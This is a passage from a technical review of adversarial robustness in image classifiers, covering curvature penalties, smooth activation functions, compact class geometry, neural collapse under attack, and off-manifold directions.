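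| TRADES | ReLU | 86.3% | 53.4% | 50.8% |
| TRADES | Softplus | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| CURE | Softplus | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Local linearity | Softplus | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

The local linearity penalty gave the highest accuracy under the strongest attack. Its accuracy differed by 3.6 points between the two attacks, compared with 8.2 for adversarial training with the same units. On ImageNet, it reached 47% accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255, measured on 1,000 test images, and trained five times faster than adversarial training. These were leading results in 2019 but are now far below the best.

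Local linearity has since been useful mainly for stabilizing adversarial training that uses little compute. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. The penalty keeps the gradients reliable during training, which is a different benefit from making the finished network harder to fool.

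### The shape of decision boundaries

Adversarial training flattens decision boundaries as well as the loss. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this directly in the space of images. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. For 50 images and ten search directions each, they computed the boundary's curvature in every direction along its surface. Measuring in the full space avoids a weakness of the usual two-dimensional plots, in which the boundary near a single image can look flat or strongly curved depending on the plane chosen, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues illustrate.

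The decision boundaries of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were flatter than those of an ordinary one, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was small in random directions and large in the directions an attack would use. The training method affected curvature and distance much more than the architecture or test accuracy.

The sign of the curvature complicates the idea that curved decision boundaries cause adversarial vulnerability. At every boundary point, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, but in ordinary networks the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image overall. Flattening such a boundary while keeping its nearest point fixed would leave the distance to that point unchanged and, on average, bring the boundary closer to the image in neighbouring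 directions.

The two kinds of network differ more clearly in how far an image must move to become adversarial. When Paiton and colleagues moved images by an $\ell_2$ length of 0.25 in the nearest adversarial direction, accuracy was 1.9% for the ordinary network and 79.9% for the adversarially trained one. In the tenth direction, the accuracies were 10.5% and 90.8%. The distance to an adversarial example also grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which counts against the early suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated points.

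### The curvature of a hidden manifold

Much less evidence links robustness to curvature inside a hidden layer. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) trained small tanh networks on a toy task with two angles as inputs. The correct output is 1 if exactly one angle lies in the upper half of its circle. The possible inputs form a surface with no intrinsic curvature, and the hidden layer bends it.

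They calculated that bending from the Jacobian $J$ of the hidden layer with respect to the two angles. The matrix $J^\top J$ gives the length in the hidden layer of any small change in the angles, and how it varies from point to point determines the Gaussian curvature, which is positive for a sphere and negative for a saddle. When they added random noise to the angles during training, the curvature near the centres of the classes fell, and it became negative beyond a certain noise level. The hidden layer also stretched the surface less near the class boundaries.

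The noise therefore lowered both the slope and the curvature, so the experiment can't separate them. Brandon and colleagues shifted inputs only along the surface of valid inputs, whereas an adversarial perturbation of a photograph can leave that surface. They also didn't run adversarial attacks on the networks.

Another of their comparisons suggests that flatter representations are not always better. Networks that started with large weights kept a mostly flat hidden manifold, while those that started with small weights developed strong peaks of curvature at the class centres. The strongly curved networks coped better with noise in the hidden layer, and only they gave correct outputs for a region of inputs left out of training. In this task, the curvature reflected a useful simplification of the input.

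### Flat minima protect only locally

A linear layer connects the flatness of the loss over the weights to its sensitivity to changes in the image. If a layer computes $w\cdot x$, a small change in $x$ has the same effect as a suitable small change in $w$. A loss that changes little when the weights are perturbed should then also change little under some perturbations of the input.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, made this argument exact for the last layer of weights. Let $\phi(x)$ be the last hidden representation, with a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a length of at least $r$. They measure sharpness as

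$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. For a network at a minimum of its loss, with $k$ classes and $m$ hidden units, a perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{\rho^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\rho^3\,k\,m\,L^6}{24\,r^3}.$$

Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term. The second term remains even at $\kappa = 0$, which limits the radius that the theorem can guarantee. With ten classes, 512 hidden units, $r = 1$ and $L = 10$, the theorem guarantees that the loss at a perfectly flat minimum rises by no more than 0.69 within a radius of only 0.0015. The true safe radius may be much larger, since Walter and colleagues did not aim for a tight bound.

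Flatness can mislead because the formula for $\kappa$ does not include the correct label, and each term $p_j(1-p_j)$ vanishes as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. A confident mistake is therefore as flat as a confident correct answer. In step-by-step measurements of a PGD attack, sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the image moved deep into the wrong class.

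They also made networks flatter after training by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor of up to 50. For most images, a very weak attack raised the loss much less after this change. But the rescaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so every adversarial example of the original network still works. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along an attack's path and then rose sharply at a point that differed from image to image.

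#### Why the loss must curve somewhere

The sudden rise is unavoidable if the flat region around each image is wide. The loss for the label "cat" has to be low at every image of a cat and high at every image of a dog, so it must climb somewhere in between. If it starts with zero slope and climbs by $c$ within a strip of width $b$, its second derivative must reach at least $2c/b^2$ somewhere in the strip. Widening the flat regions narrows the strip, and halving the strip's width quadruples this minimum.

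According to Walter's group, robustness beyond a small neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply at points away from the data manifold. Low curvature near images therefore competes with low curvature everywhere. A penalty at the training images can target curvature near them, but a limit on curvature over the whole input space also restricts how wide the safe regions can be.

### Smooth units in adversarial training

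One way to change curvature is to choose a different activation function. Softplus and several other common functions change slope gradually, without ReLU's kink. A smooth function could make a network harder to fool by improving the gradients used in adversarial training, or by making the finished network's input-output map smoother.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ran an experiment that partly separates the two. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at 4/255. In some versions, they used ReLU in the forward pass but computed gradients as if the activation were a sharper variant of softplus, $\frac{1}{10}\log(1+e^{10z})$.

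| Where the smooth function replaced ReLU | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients that generate the attacks | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients that update the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both sets of gradients | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| The whole network | Almost unchanged | 38.7% |

The networks in the first four rows all use ReLU at test time, so their maps have the same kind of kinks. Better gradients alone gave 3.9 of the 5.7 points. The other 1.8 points may come from the smoother map, but the last row is also the first in which the gradients match the network exactly, which should improve training further. Better training therefore accounts for about two thirds of the benefit, and perhaps all of it.

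More computation produced only part of this improvement. Using two attack steps instead of one raised the ReLU network's robustness by 0.6 points, but training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

Other smooth functions did even better on ImageNet. The best, SiLU (also known as Swish), multiplies $z$ by a sigmoid of $z$ and reached 42.3%. Unlike ReLU, these functions also respond to negative inputs. To control for this, Xie and colleagues built a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, which reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, which is smooth at its standard setting but has a kink at others. ELU lost 7.9 points at the setting with the sharpest kink, while a version that stays smooth lost at most 0.5 over the same range.

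The advantage is less consistent elsewhere. Compared with ReLU on CIFAR-10, softplus improved robustness by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, improved it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU made it clearly worse. Networks with SiLU or ELU also had higher training error, so they had trouble fitting the attacked training images. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, softplus improved adversarial training by 2.9 points under the strongest attack but made TRADES 0.3 points worse. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites a separate study of training settings that also found smooth functions more robust than ReLU.

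### How sharply a unit should bend

If smoothness itself were the benefit, the gentlest curves should do best. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found otherwise. They used three families of activation functions with an adjustable parameter $a$. The softplus family, for example, is

$$\sigma_a(z) = \frac1a\log(1+e^{az}),$$

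whose second derivative peaks at $a/4$. They varied the peak from gentle to almost as sharp as a ReLU's kink, trained a network adversarially at each setting, and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robustness was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, and fell on both sides. The pattern was the same for two architectures, three methods of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version.

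| Activation function | Peak second derivative | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Mish | 0.36 | 82.6% | 48.8% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Adjustable Swish | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

Three of the four standard smooth functions were less robust than ReLU. The peak alone doesn't explain the ranking, since ELU and GELU have similar peaks but differ by 8.6 points. Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the overall rise and fall appears in too many settings to be noise.

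They explain the fall at high values by sharper minima. For a network with one hidden layer, output weights $v_i$ and squared error, the second derivative of the loss with respect to an input weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$\big(v_i\,\sigma'(z_i)\,x_j\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,x_j^2,$$

where $f$ is the output and $y$ the target. The curvature of the activation function enters in proportion to the error, which stays large for longer in adversarial training. Their measurements of sharpness also had a minimum between 4 and 10. But they measured it in networks with ordinary training, and it is curvature over the weights, which protects only locally at best.

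They attribute the drop at low values to a lack of expressive power, since a gently curved unit is almost linear. But the same architecture can represent the same functions for every positive $a$, with the same decision boundaries and adversarial examples. Because $\sigma_a(z) = \sigma_1(az)/a$, rescaling the weights before and after the unit exactly compensates for a change in $a$. The other two families have the same property.

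Changing $a$ does affect where training starts and how it proceeds, because the initial weights, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights are all chosen for a certain scale. The best range of 4 to 10 therefore probably reflects standard training settings. It is good evidence that the choice of activation function matters for adversarial training, but little evidence about whether smoother maps are harder to fool.

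### Smooth units without adversarial training

Activation functions with low curvature could plausibly make a network more robust. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that the Hessian of a network's output with respect to its input depends directly on the activation function's second derivative, $\sigma''$, and finds that the Hessian's top eigenvalues are larger when the activation function is more sharply curved. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a proof that robustness rises steadily as curvature falls.

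Without adversarial training, the benefit seems to disappear. Random networks are fragile even with smooth activations, and the trained tanh networks in Gerum's experiments were fragile too. Paiton's group replaced the activation functions of their ResNet-50s with ELU so that they could compute the boundary's curvature, and found that this had "little impact" on clean or adversarial accuracy, with or without adversarial training.

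Smooth gradients can even help the attacker. Xie's group attacked an ordinarily trained ReLU network with a single step, and its accuracy fell from 16.9% to 12.9% when they used the smooth substitute to calculate the gradient. The network itself was unchanged, so the weaker attack had missed some adversarial examples because of the kinks in ReLU. An ordinary network with smooth units could thus appear more vulnerable than a ReLU network under a weak attack even if it is not. Xie's and Yu's groups compared whole networks with different units only after adversarial training. A direct test would need ordinary training for both kinds of network and an attack as strong as AutoAttack.

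Smooth units are provably useful for certification. If the curvature of the gap $F$ between two scores never exceeds $\nu$, the formula from the second-order expansion becomes a guarantee, with $F(x)$ in place of $c$ and the gradient of $F$ in place of $g$. ReLU networks generally have no such limit, because their slope jumps at each kink. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates a limit layer by layer and penalizes it during training. If no layer can lengthen a perturbation, the limit for the network is the sum of the limits for its layers.

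A certificate based on a curvature limit can guarantee a larger radius than one based on the Lipschitz constant, because it uses the slope at the image instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Suppose the gap is 1, its slope at the image is 0.2 and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius of 1. A curvature limit of 0.5 guarantees a radius of 1.64, but a limit of 5 guarantees only 0.59.

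## Training hidden layers for compact, well-separated classes

If a hidden layer places all pictures of cats close together and far from all pictures of dogs, a small shift in a cat picture's representation should leave it among the cats. Ren and colleagues based a training method called geometry-aware learning on this idea, and report that it makes networks harder to fool without adversarial training. Their main evidence comes from tests with FGSM and random noise. Research on neural collapse, in which ordinary training packs each class almost into a single point, gives a strong reason to doubt that compact classes are enough to make a network robust.

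### Training one layer at a time

Geometry-aware learning trains a fully connected network from the first hidden layer upwards. For each layer, Ren and colleagues follow four steps:

1. They freeze the layers before it and pass the training images through them.
2. They attach a temporary linear readout whose weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This readout never learns.
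3. They adjust the layer's weights to lower a loss that depends only on the layer's own activities and the random readout.
4. They discard the readout, freeze the layer and move on to the next one.

Ren and colleagues train a final readout after the last hidden layer in the usual way. Unlike backpropagation, the standard method that trains all layers together, their method never sends an error signal back through the whole network. They consider it a more plausible model of learning in the brain.

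The loss for each layer has two terms:

$$\mathcal L = \left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - R\right| + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

Here $d_F$ measures the squared distances between representations of images from different classes, and $d_B$ does the same for images from the same class. $R$ is the target for their ratio. $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy of the random readout's outputs, and $\beta$ sets its weight. $F$ stands for fermions, particles that can't share a state, and $B$ for bosons, which can. *Fermi-Bose Machine achieves both generalization and adversarial robustness* (Xie, Wang and Huang, 2024) used this metaphor for an earlier method with one hidden layer. That method set a target for the distance between classes rather than for the ratio.

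The ratio controls only how tight the classes are compared with the gaps between them. The cross-entropy determines where each class goes, because the layer has to put each class where the random readout gives it the highest score. With 1,000 units, the readout's random directions are nearly perpendicular (the typical cosine is about 0.03), which may be why the class centres in the trained networks also end up roughly perpendicular.

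The absolute value makes $R$ a target for the ratio rather than a minimum. If the ratio exceeds $R$, the loss pushes the classes closer together or lets each class spread out. The method therefore keeps some variation within each class by design.

### Total or mean distances

The paper defines the distances $d_F$ and $d_B$ inconsistently. In the training loss, they are totals over all pairs of images. In the theoretical analysis, they are means per pair, and the text that introduces $R$ also mentions mean distances. The definitions agree for two classes of equal size but not for ten classes.

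A set of 1,000 images, with 100 from each of ten classes, has 49,500 pairs within a class and 450,000 pairs across classes. If the squared distance averages 10 within a class and 11 across classes, the ratio of the across-class mean to the within-class mean is 1.1, but the ratio of the totals is 4,950,000 to 495,000, or 10.

Whether the ratio compares total or mean distances matters because Ren and colleagues describe its target as slightly above one. With ten equal classes, the ratio of total between-class distance to total within-class distance is at least about nine even if all the class centres coincide, because there are about nine times as many pairs across classes as within them. A target of 1.1 for the totals would therefore favour merging the classes. The ten-class experiments make sense only with mean distances or with a target above nine, and the main text doesn't make clear which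 they used.

A mean ratio of 1.1 also describes looser classes than the word "compact" suggests. For classes of equal size,

$$\frac{d_F}{d_B} = 1 + \frac{c^2}{2V},$$

where $V$ is the average squared distance of a representation from its class centre and $c^2$ is the average squared distance between two centres. In the example, $V$ is 5 and $c^2$ is 1. A typical representation lies 2.2 from its own centre, yet the centres are only 1 apart.

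A linear readout can still separate such classes if the layer has enough dimensions. If the spread is equal in 100 directions, the standard deviation along the line between two centres is 0.22, so the centres are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. But this separation depends on the layer having many dimensions, and an attacker only needs to move a representation along the line between two centres.

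### Results on digits and small photographs

The main experiments used networks with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units each and ten outputs. Ren and colleagues trained them on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs that they had converted to greyscale and shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. They averaged the results over ten runs. On clean images, geometry-aware learning was about as accurate as backpropagation, and accuracy was higher in deeper layers.

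They then perturbed the images with FGSM and with Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell in every network as the perturbations grew, but it fell more slowly in the deeper layers. The network trained with backpropagation was not robust. This experiment tests depth better than the one by Jiang and colleagues, who perturbed each layer's own input, because the early layers can amplify a perturbation to the image before it reaches the later ones.

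Ren's group compared many settings of $R$ and $\beta$ and plotted robustness against clean accuracy for the 25 with the best clean accuracy. They found a better balance between the two than with backpropagation. They measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, which can hide large differences. A network that keeps 90% accuracy up to a perturbation size of 0.1 and then drops to zero has the same area as one that keeps 45% up to 0.2. Pixel values in these experiments run from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.1 equals 0.05 on the more common scale from 0 to 1.

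The gain under noise is probably real, since adding noise doesn't require a useful gradient. It says little about the worst perturbation, however. The gain under FGSM has several possible explanations besides better geometry:

- FGSM relies on a linear approximation at the original image, which may get worse with each additional tanh layer. A deep layer could then look more robust because the attack on it is weaker.
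- A tanh unit with an input of 5 is on the flat part of its curve and passes on only 0.018% of a small change. After three layers of such units the gradient is minute, and even its signs may not show which perturbation would bring the units back into their steep range.
- The main text describes the comparison network only as a perceptron trained with backpropagation, without naming its activation function. If it used ReLU, some of the difference could come from the units and not from the training method.

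Either PGD with several random starts or perturbations designed on another network would test the first two explanations, but the main text reports neither. The abstract mentions black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, but the only such perturbation in the main text is random noise. Stronger tests matter because defences with a similar aim have failed almost completely on RobustBench.

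### The claim that training makes the manifolds smooth

Ren and colleagues conclude that their method produces smooth and differentiable manifolds. But a tanh network is differentiable under any training method, and the claim about smoothness relies on the converse of the differentiability theorem, which is false. Measuring slopes, or how far attacked images move, would test the conclusion more directly, but the main text reports neither.

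Ren's group also computed the entropy of each spectrum,

$$H = -\sum_n p_n \ln p_n, \qquad p_n = \frac{\lambda_n}{\sum_m \lambda_m}.$$

The entropy $H$ is 6.9 when variance is spread equally over 1,000 components and 2.3 when it is spread equally over only ten. The entropy fell from layer to layer under geometry-aware learning. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a low-dimensional "semantic manifold" emerges, which they believe makes the networks robust.

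A simpler explanation for the fall in entropy is that ten class centres span only nine dimensions, so any layer that moves the centres apart relative to the spread around them shifts variance into nine components. If every image sat exactly on its class centre, $H$ could be at most 2.2. The same shift would occur in any network that separates the training classes well, whether or not it resists attacks.

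The number of classes complicates Ren and colleagues' comparison between the bend in their layers' spectra and the one in mouse visual cortex. Sorting images into ten classes can itself make a network's spectrum bend after about nine components, an explanation that doesn't apply to the mouse. The images also affect the bend, which persisted in wider networks but changed when the experimenters destroyed the images' spatial structure and kept their other statistics.

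### The statistical-mechanics account

The paper's first version, from September 2025, explained the method's performance with an energy model whose Hebbian couplings link elements of the representation that are active together. The July 2026 revision keeps this model only as a supplement and bases its main explanation on a calculation from statistical mechanics.

The calculation covers a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 1 and −1. It replaces the absolute value in the loss with a square:

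$$\tilde{\mathcal L} = (d_F - R\,d_B)^2 + \beta \sum_\mu (y_\mu - f_\mu)^2,$$

where $f_\mu$ is the random readout's output for image $\mu$. Ren and colleagues treat the trained weights $W$ as a random draw with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2 - \frac{1}{T}\tilde{\mathcal L}\right).$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the probability is on weights with a low loss. The input to each hidden unit is a linear function of the weights, and the first term makes the weights Gaussian, so it is possible to integrate over the weights exactly. This leaves a probability distribution over the hidden units' inputs for the training images. Without the loss, these inputs would be Gaussian, with a covariance between images $\mu$ and $\nu$ of

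$$C_{\mu\nu} = \frac{x_\mu\cdot x_\nu}{\lambda N_0},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of pixels. Similar images therefore start out with similar representations, and the loss then pulls them into classes.

Ren and colleagues compared this theory with small networks that had 100 hidden units and classified images of 0s and 1s, using $R = 1.1$. Test error fell with more training data and a larger share of pairs from different classes. The ratio of distances was slightly above its target. After an FGSM attack of size 0.15, a two-dimensional map of the representations still showed separate clusters, but the boundary between them had become crowded. Such maps can distort distances, so they are weak evidence of how close an image is to the other class.

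The squared loss isn't quite equivalent to the original loss. Dividing all activities by ten leaves the ratio $d_F/d_B$ unchanged but makes $(d_F - R\,d_B)^2$ ten thousand times smaller. A more serious limit is that the calculation averages over the weights. It describes how a typical trained layer responds to images chosen in advance, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights. For the attack, Ren's group had to use the weights of particular trained networks. The theory therefore explains the arrangement of clean images better than robustness.

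#### What the earlier theory implies

The theory of the Fermi-Bose machine does include an attack, with a perturbation of fixed $\ell_2$ length. The model has one tanh unit and two Gaussian classes with a spread of $s$. If we write its clean accuracy as $\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, the formula for its accuracy under an attack of strength $\varepsilon$ simplifies to

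$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa - \frac{\varepsilon}{s}\right).$$

The simplification works because a tanh output never overshoots its target, so the gradient always pushes the score towards the wrong class. For given data, two models of this kind with the same clean accuracy are equally robust. For example, a model with 97.7% clean accuracy has 84.1% accuracy under an attack of strength $s$. The target distance between classes can therefore change robustness only by changing clean accuracy, so it can't explain why a network with compact classes would be more robust than an equally accurate one without them.

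Xie, Wang and Huang went beyond that model in experiments, training a hidden layer of 1,000 units on 1,000 handwritten digits. As the target distance between classes increased, robustness rose sharply over a narrow range, then levelled off against FGSM attacks and peaked against noise. Accuracy on clean images peaked twice, then fell back to the level of an ordinary perceptron. Raising the target helped only up to a point, and the actual distance between classes also stopped growing.

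### Why compact classes can still be fragile

A short calculation shows how much protection compactness can give. Suppose a layer's class centres are at least $c$ apart, every clean representation lies within $r$ of its own centre, and the network picks the class with the nearest centre. If the layer has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves a representation by at most $L\varepsilon$. The label is safe if

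$$r + L\varepsilon < \frac{c}{2}.$$

Making the classes more compact reduces only $r$. If $c$ is 2 and $r$ is 0.5, $L\varepsilon$ can be up to 0.5. Shrinking each class to a single point raises this limit to 1, which only doubles the perturbation that the layer is guaranteed to withstand. Any further increase depends on the slope $L$, which the distances between clean images don't determine.

Two layers can represent every clean image identically and still differ greatly in robustness. Suppose images have a strong feature $x_1$, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a faint feature $x_2$, which is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. One layer computes $\tanh(5x_1)$ and the other $\tanh(500x_2)$. Both give 0.9999 for every cat and −0.9999 for every dog, so their spectra, class centres and distances are the same. An attacker must change $x_1$ by more than 1 to fool the first layer, but can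 fool the second by changing $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.01.

Geometry-aware learning might still favour the strong feature in practice, because the layer can use it with much smaller weights. That would be a benefit, but the ratio of distances would not be the cause. Training the same network with and without the ratio term, then attacking both versions with PGD, would show whether the term improves robustness.

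### Neural collapse under attack

Ordinary training provides a large-scale test of the same question. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described a classifier's last hidden layer when training continues long after every training image is labelled correctly. The images of each class converge on their class centre. Measured from the overall mean, the centres are equally distant and separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible. For $C$ classes the cosine of that angle is $-1/(C-1)$, which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes. The readout weights line up with the centres, so the network effectively assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre.

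In neural collapse, the spread within each class goes to zero, so $d_F/d_B$ grows without limit. The classes become far more compact than geometry-aware learning aims to make them. Papyan's group expected neural collapse to help against adversarial attacks, but ordinary networks reach it and are still easy to fool.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined how an attack affects the collapsed classes. They trained two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs and attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Training images provide the most favorable test of compactness, because collapse doesn't carry over to test images even without an attack.

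Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the classes. Under PGD, the attacked images of one class no longer gathered around a common centre. When Su and colleagues instead grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them, the centre of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre of the clean images from that wrong class. They call this "cluster leaping".

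They confirmed this with targeted attacks that made the network assign every image to the next class on the list. The attacked images again formed groups at equal angles, close to the original centres, but the groups were looser and their centres differed in length. The attack had moved images almost all the way to another class, rather than just over the edge of their own, and the empty space between the classes gave no protection.

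#### Collapse in robust networks

With adversarial training, by contrast, clean and attacked training images both collapsed onto the same centres, although the attacked images were more spread out. Classifying these images by their nearest centre was then robust. The loss in adversarial training depends on the attacked images, so it is lower when the network keeps them near the right centre.

A network can also be robust without neural collapse, so collapse is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also brought the loss on the training images close to zero, but the classes remained about ten times less collapsed and their centres never reached equal angles.

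Even in the adversarially trained networks, the classes formed the regular arrangement only on training images. They lost it on attacked test images, where accuracy was below 40%. Compactness measured on the training set, even with attacks included, can therefore make the geometry look better than it is on test images.

#### Early layers

Su and colleagues also found that attacked images were about as clustered as clean ones in the earlier layers of ordinary networks. A classifier that chose the nearest class centre in an early layer labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, while the full network got almost none right. This seems to contradict Ren's finding that robustness increases with depth.

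The two experiments are hard to compare because Su's group designed the attacks against the full network, not the early-layer classifier. An attacker who knew about that classifier would probably do much better. Still, the result shows that the perturbations barely altered the early representations and grew as they passed through the network. In an ordinary network, the layers that make the classes most compact are also the ones where the attack takes effect.

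### Methods that include the attacked images

Some defences train networks to arrange classes in a particular way, but they differ on which arrangement is best. *3D-ANC* (2025), which defends networks that recognize three-dimensional shapes from sets of points, aims for equal angles between class centres, as in neural collapse. *CCAR* (2026) tries to prevent that arrangement and instead gives each class its own block of units. It argues that this leaves regions of almost no activity between the classes, which absorb adversarial perturbations. Cluster leaping weakens this argument, because collapsed classes also have empty space between them and attacks move images straight across it. Separate blocks would help if they also increased the distance between classes relative to the network's slope.

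*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020) addresses the slope more directly. It requires compact classes and also requires the representation of each adversarial example to stay close to that of the clean image it came from. This limits $L\varepsilon$ as well as $r$ in the condition above, at least for the perturbations that training generates. However, the method needs adversarial examples, which geometry-aware learning was meant to avoid.

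### Two kinds of robust geometry

A representation can vary and still be robust. Dapello, Feather and colleagues showed this in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and versions whose first stage imitates V1 and adds random noise to its responses.

They distinguished two kinds of point cloud. A class manifold contains the representations of many images from one class. An exemplar manifold contains the representations of a single image under many small perturbations, many draws of the noise, or both. The distinction matters because a class can look compact as a whole while the representation of each image in it moves a long way under attack.

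They described the clouds by their manifold capacity, the number of clouds per unit that a linear readout can separate under most random divisions into two groups. Capacity is high when the clouds are narrow and their centres are uncorrelated. The relevant width is the cloud's radius times the square root of its dimension, so a cloud with a small radius can still be hard to separate if it extends in many directions. The ratio $d_F/d_B$ doesn't capture this effect of dimension because it depends only on squared distances.

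For class manifolds, the result agreed with the intuition behind geometry-aware learning. Under PGD with budgets of up to 1/255, the classes widened fastest in the ordinary network, more slowly in the noisy ones and slowest after adversarial training. Capacity in the last hidden layer also predicted accuracy well across networks and attack strengths. But the classes in this comparison included attacked images, so the result shows that compactness under attack is associated with robustness. It leaves open whether compactness on clean images is too.

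Exemplar manifolds showed that the adversarially trained and noisy networks achieve robustness differently. Dapello's group took 100 images and used FGSM from random starting points to generate 50 versions of each, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The cloud around each image, its exemplar manifold, kept about the same width from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network but expanded in the noisy networks, as it did in the ordinary one.

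The noisy networks relied instead on the overlap between clean and attacked responses. The noise alone spreads the responses to one clean image over a wide cloud, and a small perturbation leaves the response inside that cloud. A linear classifier trained to tell clean from attacked responses at the noisy stage failed when the perturbations were small and succeeded when they were large. During training, the layers after the noise already have to cope with displacements as large as those caused by small perturbations. In the condition $r + L\varepsilon < c/2$, the noise increases $r$, which by itself should reduce robustness. The noise can still help because training with it changes the later layers, possibly including their slopes.

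In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, increasing the noise made clean and attacked images harder to tell apart, but it also made the classes overlap. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, and the noise level that gave the best accuracy under attack depended on the size of the perturbation.

An experiment with speech shows that the noise at test time accounts for only part of the benefit. Dapello and colleagues trained networks to recognize words from sound and added noise to the first stage, which imitates the ear. The noisy network was nearly as robust as an adversarially trained one at the budget they tested. Switching the noise off after training made the network less robust, but it was still clearly more robust than one trained without noise. Gradient masking by randomness can't explain this remaining gain, because there was no noise at test time. With the noise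 off, the network's exemplar manifolds resembled those of the adversarially trained network, with each sound's perturbed versions in a narrower cloud.

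## Directions away from the data and the dimension of class regions

Natural images lie on or near a data manifold that fills only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. An attacker can move an image along this manifold, for example by turning a cat's head slightly, which produces another natural image. The attacker can also move the image off the manifold by adding a faint pattern that no camera would record. According to several geometric explanations, adversarial examples arise from these directions away from the data, where training does little to constrain the network. According to others, they arise from the number of dimensions, either of the data or of the regions that a network assigns to each class. Some of these explanations contradict the smoothness account, while others are compatible with it.

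### Gentle along the data, steep across it

Suppose each input has two coordinates, all natural inputs lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, and the class depends on the sign of $x_1$. A network has one hidden unit,

$$h(x) = \tanh(x_1 + c\,x_2),$$

and predicts the class from the sign of $h$. For a natural input, $h$ is $\tanh(x_1)$ whatever the value of $c$, and its slope along the line is never more than 1.

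At the natural input $(1, 0)$, an attacker who stays on the line has to change $x_1$ by more than 1 to flip the label. If $c = 100$, changing $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.01 is enough. If $c = 0$, changing $x_2$ has no effect.

Networks with different values of $c$ represent every natural input identically, so they have the same spectrum however many clean inputs an experimenter records. The differentiability theorem can't be used to distinguish them either, because it covers only changes that turn one possible stimulus into another. To find the difference, the experimenter has to measure how the networks respond to changes off the line, by computing the full Jacobian or running an attack.

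Photographs vary slightly in almost every direction, but this may not help much. If $x_1$ had a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$ had a standard deviation of 0.0001, setting $c = 100$ would raise the variance of the unit's input by only 0.01%.

The example is evidence against inferring robustness from a spectrum, but this objection doesn't apply to limiting a network's slope, because a Lipschitz constant over the whole input space also bounds the slope in directions away from the data.

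### Weights that training never changes

Ordinary training can produce this kind of steepness by leaving part of the weights unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units and fixed output weights. For each training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's input weights is a multiple of the input. If all training inputs lie in a linear subspace, every update lies in it too, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

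If $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions are perpendicular to the data and $k$ of the $m$ units are active at an input, the slope in the perpendicular directions is very likely to be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

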